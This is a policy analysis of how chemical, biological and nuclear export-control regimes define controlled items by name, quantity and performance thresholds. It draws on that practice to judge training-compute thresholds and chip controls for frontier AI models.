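# Compute thresholds and capability-based definitions in dual-use export controls: what chemical, biological and nuclear practice implies for frontier AI

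## What a definition of a controlled item has to do

Export controls are laws that require companies, universities and individuals to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Many of them cover dual-use items, such as some industrial chemicals, machine tools and computer chips, which have both civilian and weapons uses. A government that controlled everything with a conceivable military use would halt ordinary trade, so it has to say in advance which items need permission. Governments have been writing such definitions for nuclear goods since the 1970s and for chemical goods since the 1980s. They began doing so for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, only in the 2020s, and several of the resulting rules rely on a single number, the amount of computation used to train the model.

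Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identified three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls: that governments can know whom to direct them against, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the items. The third is hard to satisfy for a general-purpose technology, because the same item can be used in a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and the definition has to pick out the dangerous cases by some observable property.

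### Licences and who grants them

The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses* defines an export licence as a government document that authorises a specific export transaction. About 95 percent of the items exported from the United States do not need one, according to the same guidance. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) puts the dual-use exports that member states authorised in 2024 at €77.6 billion, or 3 percent of all EU goods exports to the rest of the world. The US figure counts items and the EU figure measures value, so they are not directly comparable, but both indicate that licensing covers a small share of trade.

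The exporter first decides whether an export needs a licence, and the government comes in later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, sets out the steps. The exporter checks whether the regulations cover the item at all, then looks for it on the Commerce Control List, the main published American list of items whose export needs a licence to at least some destinations. An item that fits no entry falls into a residual class called EAR99 and often needs no licence. The exporter next checks a set of general prohibitions, some of which concern particular end users and end uses, and then a country chart, which has an X wherever a given entry needs a licence for a given destination. The exporter then screens the buyer and looks for a licence exception, and applies for a licence only if the transaction still needs one.

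The first person to apply a definition is usually an employee of the exporting firm, who has a data sheet and the control list but no access to intelligence about the buyer. The definition therefore has to be usable by someone who is not a weapons specialist.

### One treaty and several informal groups

Governments agree on what to list through several international bodies, most of which have no legal force of their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the exception because it is a treaty and binds every state that joins. VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states write the necessary laws, explains in its guidance *National Implementation Measures* that each state must ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals from which others are made) serve only peaceful purposes anywhere under its jurisdiction. Each state must also name a National Authority as its point of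 contact, according to the OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that carries out the Convention. The Convention's annex lists chemicals in three schedules. India's CWC National Authority says in *Fundamental Provisions* that the drafters chose these chemicals for their toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial utility.

The Australia Group coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items without a treaty of its own. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, traces the group to a 1984 United Nations investigation, which found that Iraq had used nerve agents and sulfur mustard in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought some of the precursors through legal trade. Several countries introduced their own controls in response, but these differed and buyers often evaded them, so Australia brought the governments together in Brussels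 in June 1985 to align the controls. Participants still take on no legally binding obligations, but they all require licences to export 89 chemical weapons precursors, along with specified pathogens, biological agents and production equipment.

The corresponding body for nuclear trade is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary association of 48 governments that formed after a nuclear explosion in 1974 showed that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Its legal basis is firmer than the Australia Group's in one respect, because it grew out of efforts to interpret an existing treaty duty, Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its Trigger List covers material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, and a transfer of any listed item triggers inspection arrangements, called safeguards, in the receiving country. Its Dual-Use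 List covers items that also have other industrial uses. Governments added this second list in 1992, after a party to the treaty had acquired unlisted dual-use goods to build listed ones.

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and the dual-use goods and technologies that support them, and its list is the one that includes computers and electronics. It began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, who decide by consensus and apply what they agree at national discretion. The WTO describes their decisions as "politically binding", meaning that no court enforces them. A fourth informal group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, covers missiles and other delivery systems.

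National authorities, not these informal groups, grant or refuse licences under national law, and an agreed entry has no effect on an exporter until a legislature or ministry adopts it. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the Commission shares the work of the nuclear guidelines with the Department of Energy and, for dual-use items, the Department of Commerce. In the European Union, the European Commission writes the groups' decisions into Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation, which then binds exporters in every member state. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists six such updates between September 2021 and December 2025.

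Because the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, objections from Russia, a participant, blocked proposed entries in 2022 and 2023, and several governments wrote their own controls instead. The European Union has since done the same. Its 2025 update included controls that the groups could not agree unanimously but that member states endorsed, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The update the Commission announced in September 2026 added some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

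### Compute, chips and model weights

A current AI model consists of an architecture, which fixes how the calculation runs, and a very large set of learned numbers called model weights. During training, the developer's chips run the model on enormous amounts of data and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. Anyone who has the architecture and the weights can run the model or train it further on suitable hardware.

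The word "compute" covers two quantities that matter for control. Chip performance is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second. Training compute is the total number of operations that all the chips carried out while training one model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; chip performance would then be the car's speed. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For example, ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations per second without a pause would complete about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days.

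A compute threshold can apply to a chip's performance or to the compute used to train a model, and the choice affects how easily officials can enforce it. Chips are physical goods that pass through factories and ports. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that this makes them easier to trace than data, algorithms or models, which people can copy and send at no cost. A model's weights do not record how many operations produced them, so an official who wants to check the training compute needs the developer's records or an estimate.

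Lawmakers nevertheless used training compute when they first had to specify which models deserved attention, in a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and in the EU's AI Act of 2024. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives several reasons for using it. Compute is a count, so it leaves less room for dispute than a word like "advanced". A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Every model requires it for training. Because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, a high threshold leaves out small companies and academic laboratories.

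The remaining attraction of compute is that it rises with capability, though the evidence for this is less firm. Researchers have found fairly smooth relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, or the error in its predictions. But loss is not the same as ability to do a task. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that this scoring is often appropriate, because a mathematics problem is about getting the correct answer. That seems right for regulators too, since they care whether a model can complete a harmful task, not how close it comes.

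The relationship between compute and capability weakens further over time. According to estimates the article cites, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match an earlier model's performance with a sixteenth of the compute, and the new model would fall below a threshold that once marked the frontier. Work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning on specialised data, also adds capability with comparatively few operations. Compute therefore predicts capability on average and across large differences in compute, but it is much less useful for comparing two models trained with similar amounts.

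### Four ways to define an item

The simplest way to define a controlled item is to name it. This works for chemicals because each has one accepted identity and a shipment either contains it or does not. A rule can also set a quantity to exempt small amounts. Names work less well for equipment because manufacturers keep releasing new products, so lists describe what a machine can do. They state a control parameter, which is a measured property such as volume, strength or speed, and a threshold, which is the value at which control begins. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says it words its dual-use entries narrowly, with enough technical detail to catch only what is "significant" and "controllable".

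Governments can also control an item based on who will receive it and for what purpose, rather than on its properties. Catch-all controls, for example, require a licence for an unlisted item when its end use or end user is of concern.

Training compute belongs to none of these. It is an input metric, which measures what went into making the item. A comparable entry for a machine tool would control the tool by the hours spent building it, which would be unnecessary because engineers can measure the finished tool directly. The case for an input metric in AI is that a model is difficult to measure directly and impossible to measure before training. Chip performance is also called compute, but it is an ordinary equipment parameter that a laboratory can measure on the chip itself.

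A capability-based definition, the alternative to an input metric, covers an item because of what it can do. "Capability" has two meanings here, and arguments about AI often confuse them. For equipment, it means specified performance. The manufacturer states the figure before the sale, and another laboratory can measure the same machine and get nearly the same result. For a model, it means abilities that someone has found by testing, such as whether it helps a novice make progress towards a weapon. The result then depends on which tests the evaluators chose and how hard they tried, and a model can have a dangerous ability that no test revealed. Long experience with the first kind gives some reason to prefer capability as a basis for control, but it does not show that the law can rely on the second kind to the same extent.

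### Six tests of a definition

The informal groups publish the criteria they consider when choosing items to control. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement consider whether an item is available from outside the participating states, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can write a "clear and objective specification" of it (Wassenaar Arrangement 2018). The Australia Group wants measures that impede weapons production, are practical to carry out, and do not hinder legitimate trade. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group ask whether proliferators have sought the item, how much non-nuclear industry uses it, how many suppliers exist, and whether to control alternative technical paths as well. These documents, together with the groups' practice of revising entries, support six tests, though no group publishes them as a single list.

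1. The definition tracks the harm. It catches items that make a material difference to a weapons programme or another serious danger, and few that do not.
2. It spares ordinary trade, which depends on how many legitimate buyers want the item at or above the threshold.
3. An exporter or official can check it before export, with information that exists at that point.
4. It resists substitution, meaning that a buyer cannot easily meet the same need with an item, source or service outside the control. Foreign availability, the existence of comparable items from suppliers beyond the control's reach, is one common way to fail.
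5. It gives legal certainty. Two competent people who read the entry and examine the same item reach the same answer.
6. Governments can update it as fast as the technology changes.

The tests conflict with one another. An entry that read "anything useful for making weapons" would track the harm closely but give an exporter no certainty. A single number gives a lot of certainty if everyone counts the same way, but it may track the harm badly. For training compute, there is no settled way to count. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

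Updating deserves more weight for AI than it usually gets in other fields. Decisions that the export control groups took in 2025 reached European exporters at least ten months later, on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a notice from the customs software firm AEB. A chemical doesn't change in that time, but the compute behind notable AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. A threshold updated as slowly as the European list could therefore be badly out of date on the day it took effect.

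### Triggering scrutiny or deciding the outcome

How accurate a definition must be depends on what happens to an item that crosses the threshold. The compute article recommends treating a training compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Under such a rule, a developer whose model crosses the threshold reports it or has it evaluated, and people then examine the model itself. If the model is harmless, the mistake causes only some paperwork and delay. If the law instead forbids the export of everything above the threshold, the same mistake blocks a legitimate sale without any further review of the model.

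A licence requirement sits between the two. The exporter must apply for permission, and an official who knows the destination, the buyer and the stated use may well approve the application. Licensing policy can make approval more or less likely without changing the text of the entry. If the authority refuses nearly every application for a given country, the threshold in practice decides which items can be exported there, so it needs to be as accurate as the threshold for an outright ban.

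Drafters can easily overlook that a threshold works differently for items below it. Those items get no scrutiny unless a catch-all control or another criterion covers them, so even a mild reporting rule determines the outcome for them. If a rule is based only on compute, a developer who trains a model with slightly less than the specified amount has no obligations to the regulator under that rule, however capable the model turns out to be.

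## Controlling materials by name and quantity

Chemicals and nuclear materials are easier to define than most dual-use items because laboratories can identify and weigh them, but governments rarely rely on name and weight alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines its lists of chemicals with a rule about purpose. Export controls on chemicals set no minimum tonnage, and the best-known figure in nuclear inspection, 8 kilograms of plutonium, is neither an export limit nor the minimum for a bomb. Advocates of controls on AI chips often compare computing power to enriched uranium. Whether that comparison holds depends on what the chemical and nuclear quantities are used for.

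### The purpose test

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

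The terms inside the rule are equally broad. A toxic chemical is any substance that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals through its chemical effect on the body. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage of producing one. This capability-based definition needs no amendment when a chemist makes a new compound, but on its own it would be of little use to a customs officer because it covers much of what the chemical industry makes. Chlorine, for example, which is not in any of the Convention's schedules, purifies drinking water and also killed soldiers in the First World War. A waterworks may store tonnes of it, but an army that fills shells with it has a chemical weapon.

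The condition on types and quantities lets officials check whether a stock fits the work that is supposed to use it, even though they cannot observe the holder's intention. Testing protective clothing could believably explain why a laboratory has a few grams of a nerve agent, but not hundreds of kilograms.

### Three schedules and their thresholds

The schedules have a narrower purpose than Article II. They identify chemicals for declaration and inspection and, in the words of the annex, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Convention's listing criteria weigh danger against commercial use. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, such as sarin and sulfur mustard, and similar high-risk chemicals. All have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities.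 Schedule 3 chemicals also pose a risk, but industry may make them on a large scale. One is phosgene, a weapon of the First World War that is now a raw material for plastics.

Some entries name one compound. Others describe a family by its chemical structure and give a few members as examples. A family entry covers every compound that fits the description, including any that nobody has yet sold, unless the entry exempts it.

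The Convention attaches different quantities to each schedule:

| Chemicals | A site declares above (per year) | Inspection applies above (per year) | Transfer to a state outside the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except under 100 g at a laboratory for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Same as for declaration | Prohibited |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | Prohibited |
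| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Prohibited |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Prohibited |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | No specific rule |

Schedule 1 also limits a state to one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time. The figures for Schedules 2 and 3 are reporting thresholds, not limits on production. A plant may lawfully make 10,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical if it declares the production and accepts inspection. A plant that makes 29 tonnes is below the 30-tonne threshold and has no declaration to file, but the purpose test still applies to all of it, so none may be made for weapons.

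The figures also depend on what a plant has to count. For Schedule 3, a site counts only what it produces, so a factory that buys 500 tonnes of a listed chemical and uses it all has nothing to declare. For Schedule 2, a site counts what it produces, processes or consumes, in each of the previous three years and the year ahead. Training compute figures also depend on what is counted, and the rules for that are unsettled.

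The last row of the table covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, an industry guide from the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office dated about 2014, explains that such plants may have equipment capable of making warfare agents. For these plants, the treaty uses the volume of ordinary production as a rough sign of what a site could do. This is the closest the Convention comes to a compute threshold, and crossing it only puts the site on a list from which inspectors select some plants at random.

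Amending the schedules is slow. After the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change, states have 90 days to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies them of it. States have added entries to Schedule 1 since 2018. Before a new entry takes effect, Article II already prohibits holding the chemical for use as a weapon, but the duties to declare it and accept inspection may not yet apply.

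### The Australia Group's precursor list

Unlike inspectors, officials who license exports see one shipment at a time, not a factory's annual output. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) names 91 precursors and sets no quantity threshold. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 89. Of the 91, 40 are in the Convention's schedules. The list marks 25 as "Not Listed" there and leaves the column blank for the other 26, so more than half appear to be outside the schedules.

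Some of the additions have large civilian markets. Sodium fluoride, for example, is an ingredient of many toothpastes. The two lists disagree about the compound diethylaminoethanol, which a family entry in Schedule 2 exempts but the Australia Group lists by name. Both choices can be sensible, because the exemption spares ordinary factories from declarations and inspections, while the export entry only requires an official to review a particular sale.

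National law sets the licence requirement. Under the system that the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office describes, an exporter needed permission to export any quantity of a scheduled chemical or of the additional chemicals on the export control lists. The permission specified the quantity, the buyer and the destination. Officials generally processed routine applications within 15 working days and took up to 35 for sensitive ones.

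Even a named chemical can be hard to recognise. Exporters can search the list by the number that most chemicals have in the Chemical Abstracts Service, a registry of substances. But according to a technical note, some forms of a listed chemical have different numbers, and mixtures containing it may too. The control therefore applies to chemicals with the same structural formula as a listed one, whatever name or number is on the label.

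Mixtures need their own rule, because otherwise a trace of a precursor would bring a finished product under control. The Australia Group's list sets no concentration threshold, but governments commonly add one, as a percentage of the mixture's weight, when they write the entries into national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention generally exempts low concentrations from declaration, unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical create a risk, and leaves the details to guidelines. Under UK government guidance, firms may need to declare production of a mixture that contains more than 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

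### One shipment through the tests

A hypothetical company wants to export 12 tonnes of an industrial cleaning concentrate that is 40 percent triethanolamine by weight. Its home state belongs to both the Convention and the Australia Group, and the buyer's state belongs to neither. The home state's mixture rule, also hypothetical, exempts products that contain 30 percent or less of a listed precursor.

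An exporter whose drums carry only a trade name can find triethanolamine and its registry number on the data sheet and match them to entry 46 on the Australia Group's list. Triethanolamine is also the last entry in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the exporter bought the chemical and only blended it, the 30-tonne threshold for declaring a Schedule 3 site does not apply, however much it sells. The threshold counts only production, which Article II defines as forming a chemical through a reaction, and the article treats blending as processing.

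The 12 tonnes of concentrate are 40 percent triethanolamine, which is above the mixture limit, so they need a licence. Concentration is an imperfect measure of risk. This shipment contains 4.8 tonnes of triethanolamine, while 20 tonnes of a 25 percent product would contain 5 tonnes and fall outside the entry. The Convention's wording on mixtures handles this better because it also covers total weight and ease of recovery, but exporters would find it harder to apply than a percentage.

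Because the buyer's state is outside the Convention, the exporting government must also obtain a certificate from that state. The certificate lists the types and quantities of the chemical, the end use, and the names and addresses of the end users. The state also promises in it that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again. If the ingredient were in Schedule 2, the Convention would prohibit the sale.

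The licensing officer then checks whether the quantity fits the buyer's stated purpose. The order makes sense for a large industrial laundry that uses this much concentrate every few months. But if the buyer is a small workshop that would need twenty years to use it, the officer has grounds to refuse even though every form is complete. The list brought the sale to the officer's attention, but the officer could not have decided whether to allow it from the list alone.

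### Pathogens and toxins

The Australia Group lists pathogens by name and sets no minimum quantity, because bacteria and viruses multiply. A laboratory can grow more from a small viable sample, so the weight of a shipment is almost no guide to how much the recipient could eventually have, and a threshold in grams would exempt dangerous transfers.

Toxins are poisons that living things make, but they do not reproduce, so a quantity rule can work for them. The Convention lists saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin, in Schedule 1. Countries must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days before they transfer a Schedule 1 chemical, but for transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, they may give notice as late as the time of transfer.

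### The significant quantity in nuclear inspection

Nuclear controls use quantities in two ways. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List exempts small exports of nuclear material, counted over twelve months for each recipient country, so that laboratories can trade samples. A second, much larger set of figures comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to verify that states do not divert material to weapons.

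The agency's unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", according to the agency's 2022 glossary. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium below 20 percent enrichment. The values allow for losses in processing, and the glossary warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

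Inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity of material from a given facility over an accounting period. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon components, which ranges from days for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. The amount inspectors look for and how often they inspect therefore depend on the material's form as well as its weight.

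According to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, the values came from an expert group that advised the agency and go back to a 1967 United Nations document. NRDC called them "outdated, technically erroneous, and even dangerous", and in 1994 it asked the agency to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values to an eighth, which the agency has not done. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, corrects two common readings of the figure, that it is roughly what one bomb takes and that it is the least a bomb could take. He also points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

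Moore attributes the lack of change partly to cost. Halving the plutonium value would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money, so any revision becomes a political dispute among the member states. This does not answer the technical criticism that if a state can build a weapon with less than 8 kilograms, it could divert enough plutonium for one while staying below the amount inspections aim to detect. Moore wants governments to acknowledge this gap. The same problem is likely to recur in any regime that bases its inspection budget on a single number.

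### The case for treating compute like fissile material

The plainest statement of the AI analogy is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are difficult to make and need a large industrial base, and both are physical, so officials can track them. They also argue that compute largely determines what a model can do, "just as the quantity of fissile material influences a nuclear weapon's yield", and cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between training compute and scores on standard benchmarks.

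Their proposals borrow from nuclear practice. Sellers would apply for licences that identify the chips and the recipient, but trusted companies could instead notify the authorities of every resale. Officers would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to help check that the chips were still there. They would also verify the disposal of obsolete chips.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would set standards for frontier training, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A companion agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to states whose regulation the agency had not certified. Belfield argues that suppliers are easier to supervise in AI than in the nuclear field because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three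 manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

Belfield also answers three criticisms. The first is that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. He replies that leading states already see a possible security threat and that testing models will supply better evidence. The second is that AI is intangible software. He accepts this for the finished model, but argues that training needs expensive equipment and a lot of power, and that inspectors could monitor it as they monitor uranium enrichment. The third is that the IAEA has failed. He disagrees, citing its record in building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

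### Where the analogy fails

Governments control plutonium and highly enriched uranium mainly because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. The comparison with yield misses this, though a bigger explosion is also a concern. The evidence for compute shows that models trained with more of it tend to perform better, but it does not show that a particular dangerous ability is impossible below some amount.

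The physical minimum for a nuclear explosive depends on the design and the skill of the builders, so experts can dispute the significant quantity. But physics limits how far they can disagree, and an inspection figure can remain useful for decades. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance has no known minimum of this kind and keeps falling. At the nine-month halving rate mentioned earlier, it would drop to an eighth in 27 months. That is as large a change as NRDC wanted in the plutonium value, but it would result from technical progress rather than a committee's decision. Belfield acknowledges that large algorithmic improvements, or advances in spreading training across many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling.

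Nuclear accounting also relies on material that a user can exhaust. The IAEA can end safeguards on material once a state has consumed it or diluted it beyond any relevant use. Until then, inspectors can compare what a facility should hold with what they measure, and any shortfall needs an explanation. Chips, like machine tools, can be reused, and one that has finished a training run can begin another the next day. A training run that takes 10,000 chips 100 days would take 2,500 of the same chips 400 days. Delay is a disadvantage in a fast-moving field, but a chip count only puts an upper limit on the rate of computation. Officials also need to know how long the chips ran, and on what, to work out the total.

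For that reason, a Schedule 3 chemical is in some respects a better model for chips than uranium. Schedule 3 chemicals and chips both have a large civilian market and a small number of dangerous uses, and a government can require declarations from large holders, inspect some of them, and check whether an order fits the buyer's business. Chips have one advantage over either material because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, manufacturers could design them to report their location or stop working after tampering. However, the Convention applies a purpose test in addition to its quantity thresholds, and a rule based only on compute has no equivalent test for a user who stays below the threshold.

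Controls on chips affect who can train a new model but do little about a model that already exists. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not show a loss as it would if uranium were shipped. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and treat securing weights as a separate task from controlling chips. Weights resemble a pathogen sample in that a single copy is enough to make more, so setting a minimum quantity for control would serve no purpose. The resemblance is only partial, because running a copied model still requires hardware, and a large model needs a lot of it.

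## Controlling equipment, software and know-how by performance

Control lists name chemicals and pathogens but describe most equipment by its performance. A typical entry describes what the equipment does, sets a threshold for one or more control parameters, and adds notes that exclude ordinary goods.

### The parts of an entry

The first entry in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers reaction vessels, the tanks used for chemical reactions. A vessel is covered if it holds more than 100 but less than 20,000 litres and every surface that touches the chemicals is made of a listed material, such as glass, titanium or an alloy with more than 40 percent nickel. These materials resist corrosion, so they indicate which chemicals a vessel can safely hold.

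The entry applies only to equipment that meets both conditions. The material condition excludes the ordinary steel tanks used throughout industry, and the volume condition excludes laboratory glassware. The upper volume limit presumably also excludes the very large vessels used in bulk chemical production.

The notes correct for cases where the main text alone would give the wrong result. Because the entry refers to every surface, a single rubber gasket could take a vessel outside it, so under one note exporters must ignore replaceable seals and screws. Another note excludes equipment specially designed for civil work such as food processing or water purification, but only if the design also makes it unsuitable for use with warfare agents and listed precursors. The exclusion does not cover a general-purpose vessel ordered by a food company.

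National lists then reproduce the entries under their own numbers. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) prints a code letter beneath each entry taken from an international group, so readers can trace the entry to its source.

### Fermenters

Makers of vaccines, antibiotics and food enzymes use fermenters, which are vessels for growing micro-organisms or cells under controlled conditions. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters with a total internal volume of 20 litres or more that can grow micro-organisms, or live cells for producing viruses or toxins, "without the propagation of aerosols".

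Volume roughly measures how much a site could produce in one run. The aerosol condition concerns containment. A fermenter that releases no fine droplets protects the people working beside it, and someone growing a dangerous organism needs that protection much more than a brewer does. Volume alone would extend the entry to brewing tanks, and containment alone would extend it to small benchtop research vessels. However, containment has no numerical threshold, so the exporter of a borderline vessel has to make a judgement.

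The wording has changed more than the threshold. In 2016 Australia Group members removed the word "pathogenic" before "micro-organisms". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2016 Australia Group (AG) Intersessional Decisions* (2016) explains that fermenters for harmful and harmless microbes do not differ technically. The American entry at that time referred to a "capacity" of 20 litres. The current Australia Group text refers to total internal volume, which makes clear that the space users normally leave empty at the top counts.

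The entry also covers some components, including control units that can regulate two or more conditions at once, such as temperature and acidity. It does not require a licence for fermenters below 20 litres. The Australia Group instead recommends that governments alert industry to these smaller fermenters, especially when a customer places a large combined order, because buying equipment just below a threshold is a well-known way to avoid licensing.

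### Nucleic acid synthesizers

A nucleic acid synthesizer makes DNA or RNA from a sequence that the user supplies as a computer file. The October 2025 list covers partly or fully automated machines designed to produce unbroken strands longer than 0.5 kilobases, or 500 of the chemical letters that make up a genetic sequence. Strand length indicates how close a machine's output comes to a whole gene, whereas many routine laboratory tests need only short strands.

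Earlier versions of the Australia Group's control on nucleic acid synthesizers covered machines that could make strands longer than 1.5 kilobases with an error rate below 5 percent in a single run. The control used both conditions because a long strand full of errors may have no biological function, and an accurate machine that makes only short strands is ordinary laboratory equipment. The current text lowers the length threshold to 0.5 kilobases and drops the accuracy condition. It therefore covers more machines, including some with poor output, but exporters no longer have to establish an error rate, which can vary with the sequence and the operator. After its July 2025 meeting, the Australia Group (2025) attributed that year's list changes to "emerging threats" without giving reasons for individual entries.

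The fermenter entry covers equipment "capable of" a task, while the synthesizer entry covers equipment "designed to" do one. An exporter can usually answer the design question from the manufacturer's specification, but an entry based on design may not cover a machine that skilled users can push well beyond its specification. Drafters of an AI rule would face the same choice of wording, and it would matter more because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

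### Frequency changers

Frequency changers convert mains electricity, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, to another frequency, often to control a motor's speed. Factories use them in machine tools and pumps. They are also important for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) cover frequency changers that can drive a motor, provided they have a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, operate at 600 hertz or more, and control the frequency to better than 0.2 percent.

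The frequency condition relates to how fast a motor can turn, the power condition excludes devices too weak to be of interest, and the control condition relates to how steadily the motor runs. A rule based on frequency alone would cover many machines that run fast but do not need much precision.

Manufacturers often sell the same hardware in several versions and use software to limit the performance of the cheaper ones. The nuclear list therefore also covers software and digital keys specially designed to raise an uncontrolled frequency changer to the listed performance. Further training can similarly make an AI model more capable, although no data sheet lists the gain in advance.

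The United States adds a weaker control below the main threshold. Frequency changers that operate between 300 and 600 hertz need a licence only for Iraq and Pakistan, for regional stability reasons, and for North Korea, for anti-terrorism reasons. A government can thus set different thresholds for different destinations, so the exact position of any one threshold matters less.

### Items designed for a purpose

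Some entries depend on an item's intended purpose, such as those in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List that use the phrase "especially designed or prepared". "Designed" covers equipment planned for a nuclear plant from the start, and "prepared" adds equipment adapted for one. A frequency changer built for centrifuges falls under the Trigger List, while a general-purpose model falls under the Dual-Use List if it meets the performance conditions.

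A purpose test catches custom equipment that a numerical threshold might miss. But the evidence of purpose is in design files, contracts and correspondence, which a customs officer will not find by opening the crate. Drafters sometimes add a physical property to reduce this problem. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) records one such amendment, which added "wet-proofed" to an entry for platinum-coated catalysts.

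American regulations define "specially designed" in two steps. The first covers an item if its development gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for the performance described in the control-list entry, or if it is a part for use in a listed item. The second excludes some of these items, including ordinary fasteners and parts that have the same function as, and an equivalent form to, a part already in production for uncontrolled goods. This definition gives exporters more certainty than the phrase alone, but they still need to know a product's development history.

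### Know-how and the word "required"

Control lists cover "technology" as well as machines, because a buyer could otherwise obtain the plans for a controlled machine and build it. "Technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item, including blueprints, formulae, manuals, training and advice. Transferring it in any medium, even by telephone, can be an export.

Most of the knowledge that goes into a controlled machine also goes into uncontrolled ones. The American regulations therefore limit many technology entries to what is "required", meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for achieving the controlled performance. In their example, a product is controlled if it operates at 400 megahertz or above. Techniques A, B and C alone achieve no more than 399 megahertz, so none of them is required. Adding D and E brings the product to 400, so the control applies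 to those two. The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group use a looser phrase, technology "directly associated with" a listed item.

If a law defined a controlled AI model by its training compute, the "required" test would be awkward to apply. A developer can often cross a compute threshold by running much the same code on more chips or for longer, and then no separate know-how accounts for the crossing. Very large training runs do need special engineering to keep thousands of chips working together, and that engineering might count as required. But a method that made a model more capable without using more compute would not count, because it would not help a developer reach the threshold.

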